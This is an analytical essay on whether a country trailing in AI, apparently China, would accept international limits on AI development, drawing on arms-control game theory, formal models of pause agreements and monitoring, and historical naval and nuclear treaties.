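Pressure that makes China more willing to sign should also make the United States less willing, because a country with a two-year lead may see no point in stopping a race it expects to win. In a memorandum from the time of the Cuban and Berlin crises, RAND, an American research organization, examined how the Soviet Union might exploit arms control while the United States was ahead. RAND worried that some agreements could serve dangerous Soviet objectives even with adequate inspection. McGuire does not say why Washington would still accept constraints on its own AI after his policy had succeeded.

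He identifies one shared interest that would remain even if one country had a large lead. A terrorist who used an AI model to develop a biological weapon could threaten both countries. This threat might support rules on releasing dangerous models, but it is a weaker reason for the leading country to stop developing them.

The possibility of losing control of AI gives the leading state a stronger reason to accept a limit. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake, the competition may start a war, or humans may lose control of the systems they build. A larger lead directly reduces only the first. It may also let the leader be more cautious without falling behind, as in Amodei's lead-preserving slowdown. But the leader would probably accept a complete stop only if it feared the technology itself. If American leaders came to fear it that much, their fear would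 explain the agreement more than China's lag would.

### Inspection and the fear of betrayal

A state that stops while it is behind also has to worry that the leader will break its word. The leader would have more chips to restart with, and the follower might be unable to respond. Inspections meant to reduce this danger can make it worse, as *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows.

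In their model, state B can arm and state A can monitor it. B may stay closed, which leaves A with spies, intercepted messages and satellites, or it may open itself to inspectors. Under a deal, A offers B better terms on the issues they dispute, and B does not arm. B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded. The attempt costs B *k*, and δ discounts future payoffs. *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than punished by A. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and it is also the most A can offer as a reward. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is the profit it expects to make.

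If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempted B was to cheat. In practice, inspectors also learn where B's bases are and how well it could defend them, and some inspectors may be spies. This knowledge would help A in a conflict, so if B opens up too far, A does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. B foresees this and refuses. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter B from cheating but not so much that A is tempted to break it, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

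Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the disarmament of Iraq, the interwar competition among the great powers, and the Cold War. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

China would be a hard case by their criteria, because the conflict between openness and security is worst in secretive states, at sites that hold other secrets, and for activities that resemble civilian work. AI data centers can serve civilian and military users with the same equipment. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states hesitate to limit technologies with valuable civilian uses. An inspector counting chips in a Chinese cluster might also learn how well Huawei's newest systems work, how much China depends on smuggled chips, and which buildings to attack in a crisis.

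Negotiators can reduce the danger by choosing limits that need less intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, and they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, which are not large physical objects. AI has features of both, because outsiders can find a large data center from satellite images and its electricity use but cannot see what its chips are computing. A limit on the size and number of clusters would therefore expose less than a limit on particular kinds of training, which inspectors could check only by examining the training itself.

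China's lag could also make monitoring easier. A country with little compute is less likely to succeed quickly with a secret project, so λ is lower, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that A can then accept less intrusive monitoring. This supports McGuire's view that a weaker China would be more likely to comply, without relying on his assumption that American AI could detect the cheating.

Coe and Vaynman observe that holding a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because cheating from zero would change the balance more. In one outcome of the model in Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), two equal states build weapons until neither would gain enough from a single period of breakout to justify it. A ban on superintelligence would keep both countries at zero, where one secret success might decide the contest.

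### Doubt about superintelligence

The bargaining argument also depends on the trailing state believing that losing the race would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They acknowledge doubts about whether AI will bring very rapid change, since even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they alter an economy. A government that shared those doubts could regard AI as an ordinary industry, in which the second-best producer still earns money. It might even be content to let its rival spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing something that would never arrive.

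The best reply to this objection is that such a government would also give up little by promising never to build superintelligence, especially if the other side believes in the danger and will offer concessions in return. This works only for a ban that leaves ordinary AI alone. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes inspectors and a low cap on training runs, so a skeptical government would have to make real sacrifices to prevent something it considered imaginary.

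Chinese leaders' beliefs about AI may change as it improves. McGuire's argument depends on Beijing coming to see American AI as a profound threat, so a wider gap would not be enough to make China want limits if its leaders thought the leading models were merely better products. But if they did come to see American AI as a threat, they might respond by trying harder to build superintelligence themselves. Rendall and colleagues warn that an intense arms race might start if countries believe that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world.

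### What a trailing state can do instead

A trailing state would weigh a limit against its other options, the most obvious of which is racing. Racing makes sense for a government that expects better algorithms or domestic chips to close the gap, and perhaps for one that expects to lose but distrusts every agreement on offer.

The strategy that JPMorganChase attributes to China, following the leader at low cost, is less risky than racing to lead. It improves China's position if there is no agreement, so a limit has to offer China more than it would if the only alternative were to spend heavily and lose.

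The trailing state could also negotiate without settling. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Schelling with the idea that each party weighs the shared benefits of cooperation against its wish for the best possible terms. A state that expects to grow stronger can get better terms by waiting, while one that is falling behind should settle before its position gets worse. McGuire's policy could therefore encourage Beijing to settle early if it expected the gap to widen, or to stall if it expected the controls to fail or a later administration to relax them.

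Long negotiations can themselves be useful to a trailing state. McGuire believes China values AI safety talks as a way to get American technology. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington becomes so attached to the arms control process that it hesitates to act against violations. If so, a trailing state might gain by staying in the process while working on its own program. The institute is a critic of arms control, but Beijing could draw the same conclusion.

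Sabotage would let the trailing state hold back the leader without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one country sought unilateral dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could secretly degrade its training runs with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strike its data centers. They would have a motive because a leader that kept control of its AI could dominate them, and one that lost control would endanger every country.

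Hendrycks and colleagues consider this kind of sabotage relatively easy and think the AI powers already face the threat of it. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, place AI facilities far from cities, and allow some transparency into data centers. Such transparency would bring back some of the risks that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Sabotage appeals to a country short of chips because disabling a data center should cost far less than matching it. A government confident that it could do this would have less need for a treaty. But the threat would also reduce what the leader could expect to gain from racing. A compute gap makes the trailing country more willing to agree to limits and the leader less willing, whereas a mutual threat of sabotage makes the race worse for both. Sabotage could therefore replace an agreement or help bring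 one about.

China might not be able to rely on threatening to attack an American AI project. It would have to know when the project had become dangerous enough to justify an attack, and act before the project gave the United States a better defense. A missile strike on an American data center would risk war between nuclear powers. A cyberattack would be less dangerous, but it might only delay the project, and a country with much better AI might be much better at stopping it. A wider gap could therefore weaken China's threat as well as its chances in the race. It could also persuade Beijing to attack while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the pursuit of a breakthrough in AI could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

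## Formal models of a leader and a follower

A country that stops developing AI needs to know how long it would have to react if its rival secretly continued. The bargaining arguments don't give a figure, but Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates one for a leading and a following country that agree to pause, in the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*. The paper doesn't name the countries, though the follower is six months behind, close to China's measured lag. In the model, a follower that is short of compute is easier to hold to an agreement, but the shortage does not by itself give it more to gain from signing one.

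### How fast a follower catches up

The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader gets from one point to the other in 18 months. Gan measures capability between them on a scale from 0 to 1. If *F* is the leader's capability and *f* the follower's, the follower progresses at the rate

d*f*/d*t* = *a* · e^(γ*t*) · φ(*f*)/φ(0) + δ(*F* − *f*)

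The first term is the follower's own research, which begins at speed *a* and grows at rate γ as the follower adds compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that research speeds up only with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles once a year. The ratio φ(*f*)/φ(0) represents how much AI helps AI research, and it rises tenfold over the scale. The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap (10.6 percent in the main example) by learning from the leader.

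Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, because a leader that has stopped has less and less left to teach. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead would suggest. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a*, it would close a gap *G* in

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ

months. When diffusion initially contributes four times as much as own research, this comes to about twice the original lead.

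Gan solved for the values of *a* and δ that reproduce the six-month lag and a catch-up time of 12 months, both of which come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan did not measure any of these quantities. The values of *a* and δ imply that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research is only what it could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

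In the first year of a pause, the follower's participation adds little safety. If both countries race, the modeled chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27 percent. An agreement allows the pause to continue without the follower overtaking the leader. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's program. If both programs run to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent after a 12-month pause by the leader alone and 79 percent after a 24-month mutual pause.

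The leader could also slow down instead of halting. It keeps its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, and in the main example keeping that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute. But a slowdown imposed by a monthly ceiling on risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it holds the leader back late in the process, when the follower can catch up with equally powerful systems and less safety research.

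### The four payoffs

To find out whether an agreement would hold, Gan gives each country a payoff for each combination of pausing and advancing. Survival is worth 1, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4. Let *c* be the share of control a country would have in an open race, which is one half for each country in the main example. The payoffs are:

- If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 4*c*) − 0.2, or 2.5.
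- If one country advances and the other never responds, the first gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.
- If both advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 4*c*) − 0.8, or 1.0.
- If a country waits while its rival advances, it gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2, or 0.6.

The multipliers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are the chances of avoiding a catastrophe when neither, one or both countries advance. The model deducts 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing.

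Each country does better when both pause than when both race, but without monitoring each would advance whatever the other did, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. The gain from cooperating is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saving the cost of development. Each country can spend anything less than 1.5 on monitoring and still be better off than in a race.

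### What monitoring has to achieve

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of findings per month while a country is cheating. If the response window is *w* months, inspectors discover a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other country then restarts, and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating does not pay as long as

e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

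or *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs.

Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*, and a country signs only if that is no more than its gain of 1.5. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

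Gan sets the follower's window equal to the time it needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting the leader's program. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so an agreement is possible. But a race between the two countries remains a stable outcome, because neither would stop if it expected the other to continue.

At the start, the required monitoring catches only 32 percent of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter a breakout because one that would probably succeed can still be worth less than a safe agreement. Few governments would rely on odds like these for their security. To catch 90 percent of breakouts within 12 months, *m* would have to be ln(10)/12, or 0.19, more than three times what either country would accept.

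### Why the window shrinks

Both countries keep adding compute during the pause. If the follower starts cheating later, it has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though the capability gap has not changed. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. It reaches the 6.89-month minimum at month 18.9, the last review date at which both governments would still choose to continue.

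The date depends heavily on Gan's inputs. If restarting the leader's program takes two months, the date moves to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because cooperating is then safer. The AI Futures Project's own plan calls for a five-year pause, far longer than any of these.

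In this model, only compute growth shortens the window. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last date is month 10.9. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding compute would therefore keep the window from shrinking.

### A narrower gap

An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower has more compute. Gan keeps the lag at six months and shifts the source of the follower's progress from diffusion to its own research, whose contribution does not shrink as the gap closes. The compute shares in the table follow from the paper's square-root rule.

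| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last supportable review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (main example) | 81% | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | Never |

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time drops from 12.0 months to 4.4, and Gan calculates that deterrence requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement cannot start at the baseline cost. Halving the cost lowers the minimum window to 3.45 months, so the agreement can start, but by the paper's formula it would last only about five months. A longer capability lag can make up for a smaller compute gap. Without diffusion, an agreement at the baseline cost needs a lag of at least 11.6 months if the two countries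 have equal compute, but only 4.9 months if the follower has a quarter of the leader's.

China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States. That would put it between the second and third rows of the table, with an agreement lasting between two and a half and eight months. The follower in the main example is much weaker. However, national totals are a poor guide to research compute, and the ratio may have changed by the time AI can automate its own engineering. If China's compute fell to 4 percent of the American total, roughly the current ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, the agreement would last longer.

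Like Coe and Vaynman's model, this one gives some support to McGuire's view that a weaker China would be more likely to comply. It does so because a slower follower leaves more time for ordinary monitoring to work.

If the two countries are equal in capability as well as compute, a breakout immediately puts the cheater ahead. If even the smallest lead is decisive, no monitoring can deter it. Gan therefore considers how large a lead the cheater would need. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, an agreement is never possible. If the cheater needs a lead of 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If it has to complete the whole 18 months, the agreement can last until month 22.8.

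### Whether weakness raises the follower's gain

The results so far assume that both countries expect equal control in a race. A follower would probably expect less, and Gan finds that this makes the follower harder to deter. If the leader expects 55 percent of control, the last review date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 percent it moves to month 2.9. This is because the follower has less to gain from an agreement that keeps the same split, while a successful breakout is worth as much to it as before.

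The payoff formulas also show how the terms of an agreement affect each country's gain. Gan does not give the figures for the two unequal cases below, which come from putting other control shares into the formulas. Suppose the follower would have 40 percent of control in a race and the leader 60. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 2.6 − 0.8 = 0.76 to the follower and 1.24 to the leader. An agreement that keeps this split is worth 0.9 × 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.14 to the follower and 2.86 to the leader. An agreement that grants parity is worth 2.5 to each.

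| Control in a race (follower/leader) | Control under the agreement | Follower's gain | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 40/60 | 40/60 | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| 40/60 | 50/50 | 1.74 | 1.26 |

If the agreement keeps the same split of control, the weaker follower gains less than an equal would. Much of the benefit of pausing is a lower chance of losing everything in a catastrophe, and a country that expects a smaller share has less to lose. Being weaker increases the follower's gain only if the agreement improves its position. In this example, the follower would need more than about 43 percent of control under the agreement to gain more than an equal's 1.5.

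The two gains add up to 3 in every row. As in the bargaining argument, inequality changes how the countries divide the benefit but not its size. A freeze resembles the second row because it preserves the leader's advantage. A ban that treated both countries alike would be closer to the third row.

Better terms would also make the follower more likely to comply. By the same formulas, and with the paper's other assumptions unchanged, the parity agreement could last until about month 17, while the one that keeps the 40/60 split could last until month 2.9. Under parity, the leader gains less and so will pay for less monitoring, but the follower is much less tempted to cheat. The leader still does better than it would by racing, though it would prefer the agreement that kept its advantage if it believed the follower would comply.

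### Hardware limits and slower diffusion

Washington can lengthen the follower's catch-up time by restricting its compute or by keeping American research secret. Gan tests three versions of this, all starting from a 12-month catch-up time:

- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months.
- Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by 25 percent lengthens it to 13.5 months.
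- Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months.

The first two are stylized versions of hardware restrictions, and their effect is small because this follower gets only a fifth of its initial progress from its own research. Under the square-root rule, slowing that research by 25 percent would require cutting the follower's compute by about 44 percent, a large cut for an extra month and a half.

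Slower diffusion has a larger effect partly because Gan models a larger cut. In the simplified version of the model, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. But a 10 percent cut in research requires a 19 percent cut in compute, so chip controls are the less efficient tool. Protecting research secrets and preventing distillation might add more time, though Gan does not estimate what either policy would cost or whether it would work.

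If the leader uses the extra months to pause for longer, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 24 percent with either hardware restriction, and to 18 percent with slower diffusion.

These results probably understate what chip controls could do over many years, because Gan starts every case with the same six-month lag. Controls that doubled the lag before the pause began would have a larger effect. They could also undermine the agreement, since a wider lead might convince the follower that it would get very little control in a race. That would make the follower harder to deter, even though the longer catch-up time would make it easier to deter. Gan acknowledges that these effects would oppose each other but does not link them in the model, so the paper doesn't show whether maximum pressure would help on balance.

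### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. Gan also chose the inputs for costs, monitoring technology and the risks that governments perceive. Gan is the paper's sole author and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft. The paper's dates are useful for comparing cases, but not for forecasting how long a real agreement would last.

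The outcome depends heavily on the perceived risk of a race, which is 40 percent in the payoffs above but 80 percent in the same paper's model of AI development. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by joining a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it from breaking out. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28 percent risk from a race, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost as soon as it begins.

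Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader counts as winning. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day and went unnoticed for 36 months would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead for something, such as an attack. A China as short of compute as this follower might therefore have less reason to cheat than the model implies.

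The opposite danger, that the leader cheats, gets much less attention, though it would worry Beijing most. Gan assumes that the follower, which represents China in the model, would have 12 months to respond throughout the pause. If that response time also shrank as compute grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress gave the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement would last until month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

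Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out the harm that inspections can do to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman emphasize. Including that harm would reduce the gain from an agreement, perhaps more for a secretive follower than for a leader whose companies publish much of what they build. Repeated agreements could increase the gain, because a country that cheated would lose the benefit of future cooperation.

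### How other models treat a laggard

A second model is less favorable to the idea that trailing makes a country want a limit. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it built. Each state will pause alongside the other if the cost of losing control, *C*, is high enough. A safe victory is worth 1, and *q* is the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The conditions for pausing are

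Laggard: *C* ≥ *Kq* − 1

Leader: *C* ≥ *K*(1 − *q*) − 1

The constant *K* depends on how much the winner gains over the loser and how uncertain the technology is. It is about 3.5 in one of the paper's settings, where the winner takes everything and the uncertainty is moderate. A wider gap between the states makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. At even odds, both states pause if *C* is at least 0.76. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, it pauses whatever the value of *C*, but the laggard pauses only if *C* is at least 1.8.

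This is because the states take the same risk for different rewards. A leader that races mostly risks victories it would have had without racing. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, only about 11 percent of its victories in a race would be ones it could not have won by pausing, compared with about 42 percent of the laggard's. Roussel and colleagues call the result, in which a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races, "subversion."

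In this model, however, the contest continues during a pause. Both states develop AI more safely, but one of them still wins, and the leader's odds are the same as before. That describes a freeze or a joint slowdown better than a ban. The laggard's odds stay poor unless it cheats, so it has little reason to favor a pause. A ban would at least end the leader's chance of winning as well as its own. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad.

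*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race with no agreement. Each state chooses how much of its capability to spend on safety, and this spending makes it less likely to win. In the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, each state knows the other's capability, and losing to the rival is nearly as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.45 ahead on the model's scale chooses a safety level of 0.5 out of 1, and the laggard chooses 0.05. If the gap is half as wide, both levels fall by half. A large gap that both states can see makes the race safer because spending less on safety would not change the result, while a close race leads both to spend less.

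When capabilities are secret, the danger comes from states that believe they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile program of the late 1950s, which Washington rushed because it wrongly thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. Their model gives no single answer for China because it treats capability as one number, whereas China is far behind in chips and only months behind in the quality of its AI models.

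Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar conclusion about laggards from a model in which both sides accumulate knowledge over time. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. One that is hostile and fairly close behind uses it anyway, because it has a chance of winning only if it takes risks. China in 2026 looks more like the second kind. If the gap widened, China might therefore act more dangerously at first and give up only once the gap was very wide.

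There is a little experimental evidence for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' position in a simulated race affected how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and participants' attitudes to it. The effect of falling behind was not a preregistered hypothesis and needs replication. Participants were also playing a game as individuals, without the advisers or institutions that shape a government's decisions.

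A laggard may also need some strength to get a deal worth having. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind cannot threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to offer it anything. Offering money instead does not work, because the leader will stop paying once it is far enough ahead, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. By this logic, chip controls that left China unable to compete would also remove Washington's main reason to keep any promise it had made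 to get China to sign.

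## Past arms agreements in which one side trailed

Whether a trailing state has more reason to accept a limit depends on which model is used. Governments that were behind in past arms races responded in different ways. Russia proposed a freeze in 1899. Japan signed one in 1922 and abandoned it in the 1930s. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for atomic energy in 1946, signed a treaty on missile defense in 1972, and tried in 1986 to restrict an American program it feared it could not match.

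### Russia proposes a freeze, 1899

In 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, invited the other powers to a conference in the name of Tsar Nicholas II. Hawkins (1986) explains in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that Russia wanted to stop armaments from growing, without reducing them or upsetting the balance of power. The public, however, expected disarmament.

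Other governments doubted Russia's motives. 239 Days' *The Collapse of the Long Peace* (2015), a popular history, reports that many delegates suspected Russia of acting out of fear, because Britain and Germany were arming quickly and Russia could not afford modern rapid-fire field guns. A history quoted by Econlib says that the finance minister, Count Witte, pushed the Tsar into the initiative for "very realistic considerations". The Russian historian Istyagin, who worked from archives, puts more weight on the diplomats' alliance with the international peace movement and their argument that a world war would ruin all who fought in it. Russia may have wanted a freeze both because it was falling behind and because it thought a world war could ruin every country involved.

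At The Hague, the Russian delegates proposed that the powers freeze the size of their armies for five years. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that Germans were not collapsing under the cost of their army. He also argued that the number of soldiers was a poor measure of strength, since a state could grow stronger by building railways without enlarging its army. The same objection applies to any limit on AI that counts only chips or only the size of training runs.

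Russia offered Germany nothing in return for giving up its advantage and had not set an example itself. *The Czar and Peace*, a January 1899 report in the Waikato Argus, relayed a claim from Berlin that Germany had hurried to enlarge its army because the Tsar had not cut his own planned armaments. The conference rejected the freeze and, according to History Today's *Hague Rules OK*, rewrote the laws of war instead. Russia adopted its own rapid-fire gun within a few years, so it was able to afford the race it had wanted to avoid.

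### Japan accepts a smaller fleet, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began building new battleships. When the Washington Conference opened in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to stop building them and to scrap some if the others did the same. He proposed a ratio of 10:10:6 in capital ships, the largest warships, with Japan third. The treaty capped the United States and Britain at 525,000 tons each and Japan at 315,000, according to EBSCO.

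Japan's navy had insisted since 1907 on a fleet 70 percent as strong as America's. According to the historian Sadao Asada's chapter in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994), this was because Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. With Japan at 70 percent, the American fleet would be 10/7, or 1.43, times as strong, which was too weak to attack. With Japan at 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was enough. The American navy made much the same calculation, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so the US delegation insisted on 60 percent.

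Two Japanese admirals named Kato recognized America's far greater industrial power but drew opposite conclusions about whether to accept the ratio. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, thought Japan could not win a building race. In 1919 he had told a parliamentary committee that it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". He preferred a limit to financial ruin. Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, opposed the ratio, arguing that Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime because the United States could build ships so fast once a war began.

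The minister prevailed. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American diplomatic record from 1936, quotes the minutes of a meeting on December 2, 1921. Kato Tomosaburo said he still believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent, but asked for help in justifying 60 percent to his own people. He suggested that the United States stop fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some smaller islands unfortified. Hughes would consider this only together with the American ratio and a wider Pacific treaty. The final agreement froze fortifications on most of the islands but exempted Hawaii.

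This trade did more for Japan than ten points of tonnage might have. Without large bases in the western Pacific, the American fleet would have struggled to fight there. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the deal gave Japan naval dominance in that region despite its smaller fleet. It adds that Hughes agreed because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for the bases anyway.

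In return, the United States got Japan to give up most of its battleship program and its 20-year alliance with Britain. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (Teaching American History) described the broader American objective as improving conditions in the Far East to make a Pacific war less likely. Hughes also knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent if it had to, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams without Kato's knowledge.

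### Japan leaves the agreement

The treaty capped only the largest ships and aircraft carriers, so the navies began to compete in cruisers and submarines. Japan built large, fast submarines to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Its commanders also trained harder to try to make up for the missing ten percentage points of tonnage. In one night exercise in 1927, four warships were involved in collisions that caused 120 casualties.

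The treaty had little political support from the start. Kato Tomosaburo had ignored a committee of his officers, who wanted at least 70 percent, and had overruled Kato Kanji in Washington. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kato Kanji was heard shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." Early in 1923 the naval and army staffs adopted a defense policy that treated a clash with the United States as inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo, already ill, reluctantly consented to it and died that August. Asada shows that the treaty's opponents then took over senior posts in the navy.

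Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan nearly 70 percent of American tonnage in smaller warships. Nationalists saw it as a betrayal, and one of them shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Japan had accepted a freeze when it was pessimistic, but at the next naval conference it demanded a "common upper limit" for the three fleets. Its delegates walked out when Britain and the United States refused.

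Japan's position had improved somewhat in the meantime. The United States had let its fleet fall below the treaty limits for a decade, while Japan had built nearly up to its own. But American industry was still far larger, and in 1934 Congress voted to build up to the limits, so Kato Tomosaburo's forecast of 1919 still held. The larger change was in Japan's leadership and its aims. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its leaders now saw American naval superiority as an obstacle to their plans for China.

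After the limits ended, the race went as he had predicted. In 1940 Congress approved an enormous naval expansion that would have left Japan's fleet at well below 60 percent of the American fleet's size within a few years. This was one of several reasons Japan attacked in 1941, while its fleet was still relatively strong.

American officials concluded that they had made a bad trade. At the meeting Pell recorded in 1936, the diplomat Norman Davis said that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for political stability, and had got extreme instability. The group refused to renew only the ban on fortifications. Goldstein and Maurer also blame the treaty for slowing British and American rearmament in the 1930s. Still, it restrained battleship building for almost 15 years, and Japan left openly. The notice period gave the other side time to respond, which a secret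 breakout would not have done.

### The Soviet Union refuses the Baruch Plan, 1946

Rendall and colleagues note that some writers want to place advanced AI research under an international monopoly modeled on the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented that plan to the United Nations in June 1946, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

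The plan would have created an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mines to reactors, and to inspect the rest. No country could have used its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock, but only once the controls were working.

The plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own program while the United States still had bombs. It would eventually have banned the weapons for both countries, but until then it would have preserved the American monopoly. Even after the United States gave up its last bomb, its scientists would have known how to build another.

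Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which every country would renounce atomic weapons at once and destroy its stock within three months. Each government would punish its own violators. That would have eliminated the American lead immediately and left Soviet laboratories free to continue in secret. Washington wanted inspection first. Ernest May writes in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection that skeptics in these debates cited the naval treaties as evidence that an agreement needed strict enforcement.

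The Soviet Union also had good reason to think it could catch up. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and his spies had obtained details of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. It is hard to say how much this expectation mattered, because Stalin would probably have refused foreign inspectors even if his scientists had been making no progress. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

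### Each side stops the race it was losing, 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming missiles. In the 1960s American officials began to worry that such systems would lead each side to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses. When President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defensive weapons saved lives. The Soviet Union was then building a system around Moscow, and the United States had not deployed one.

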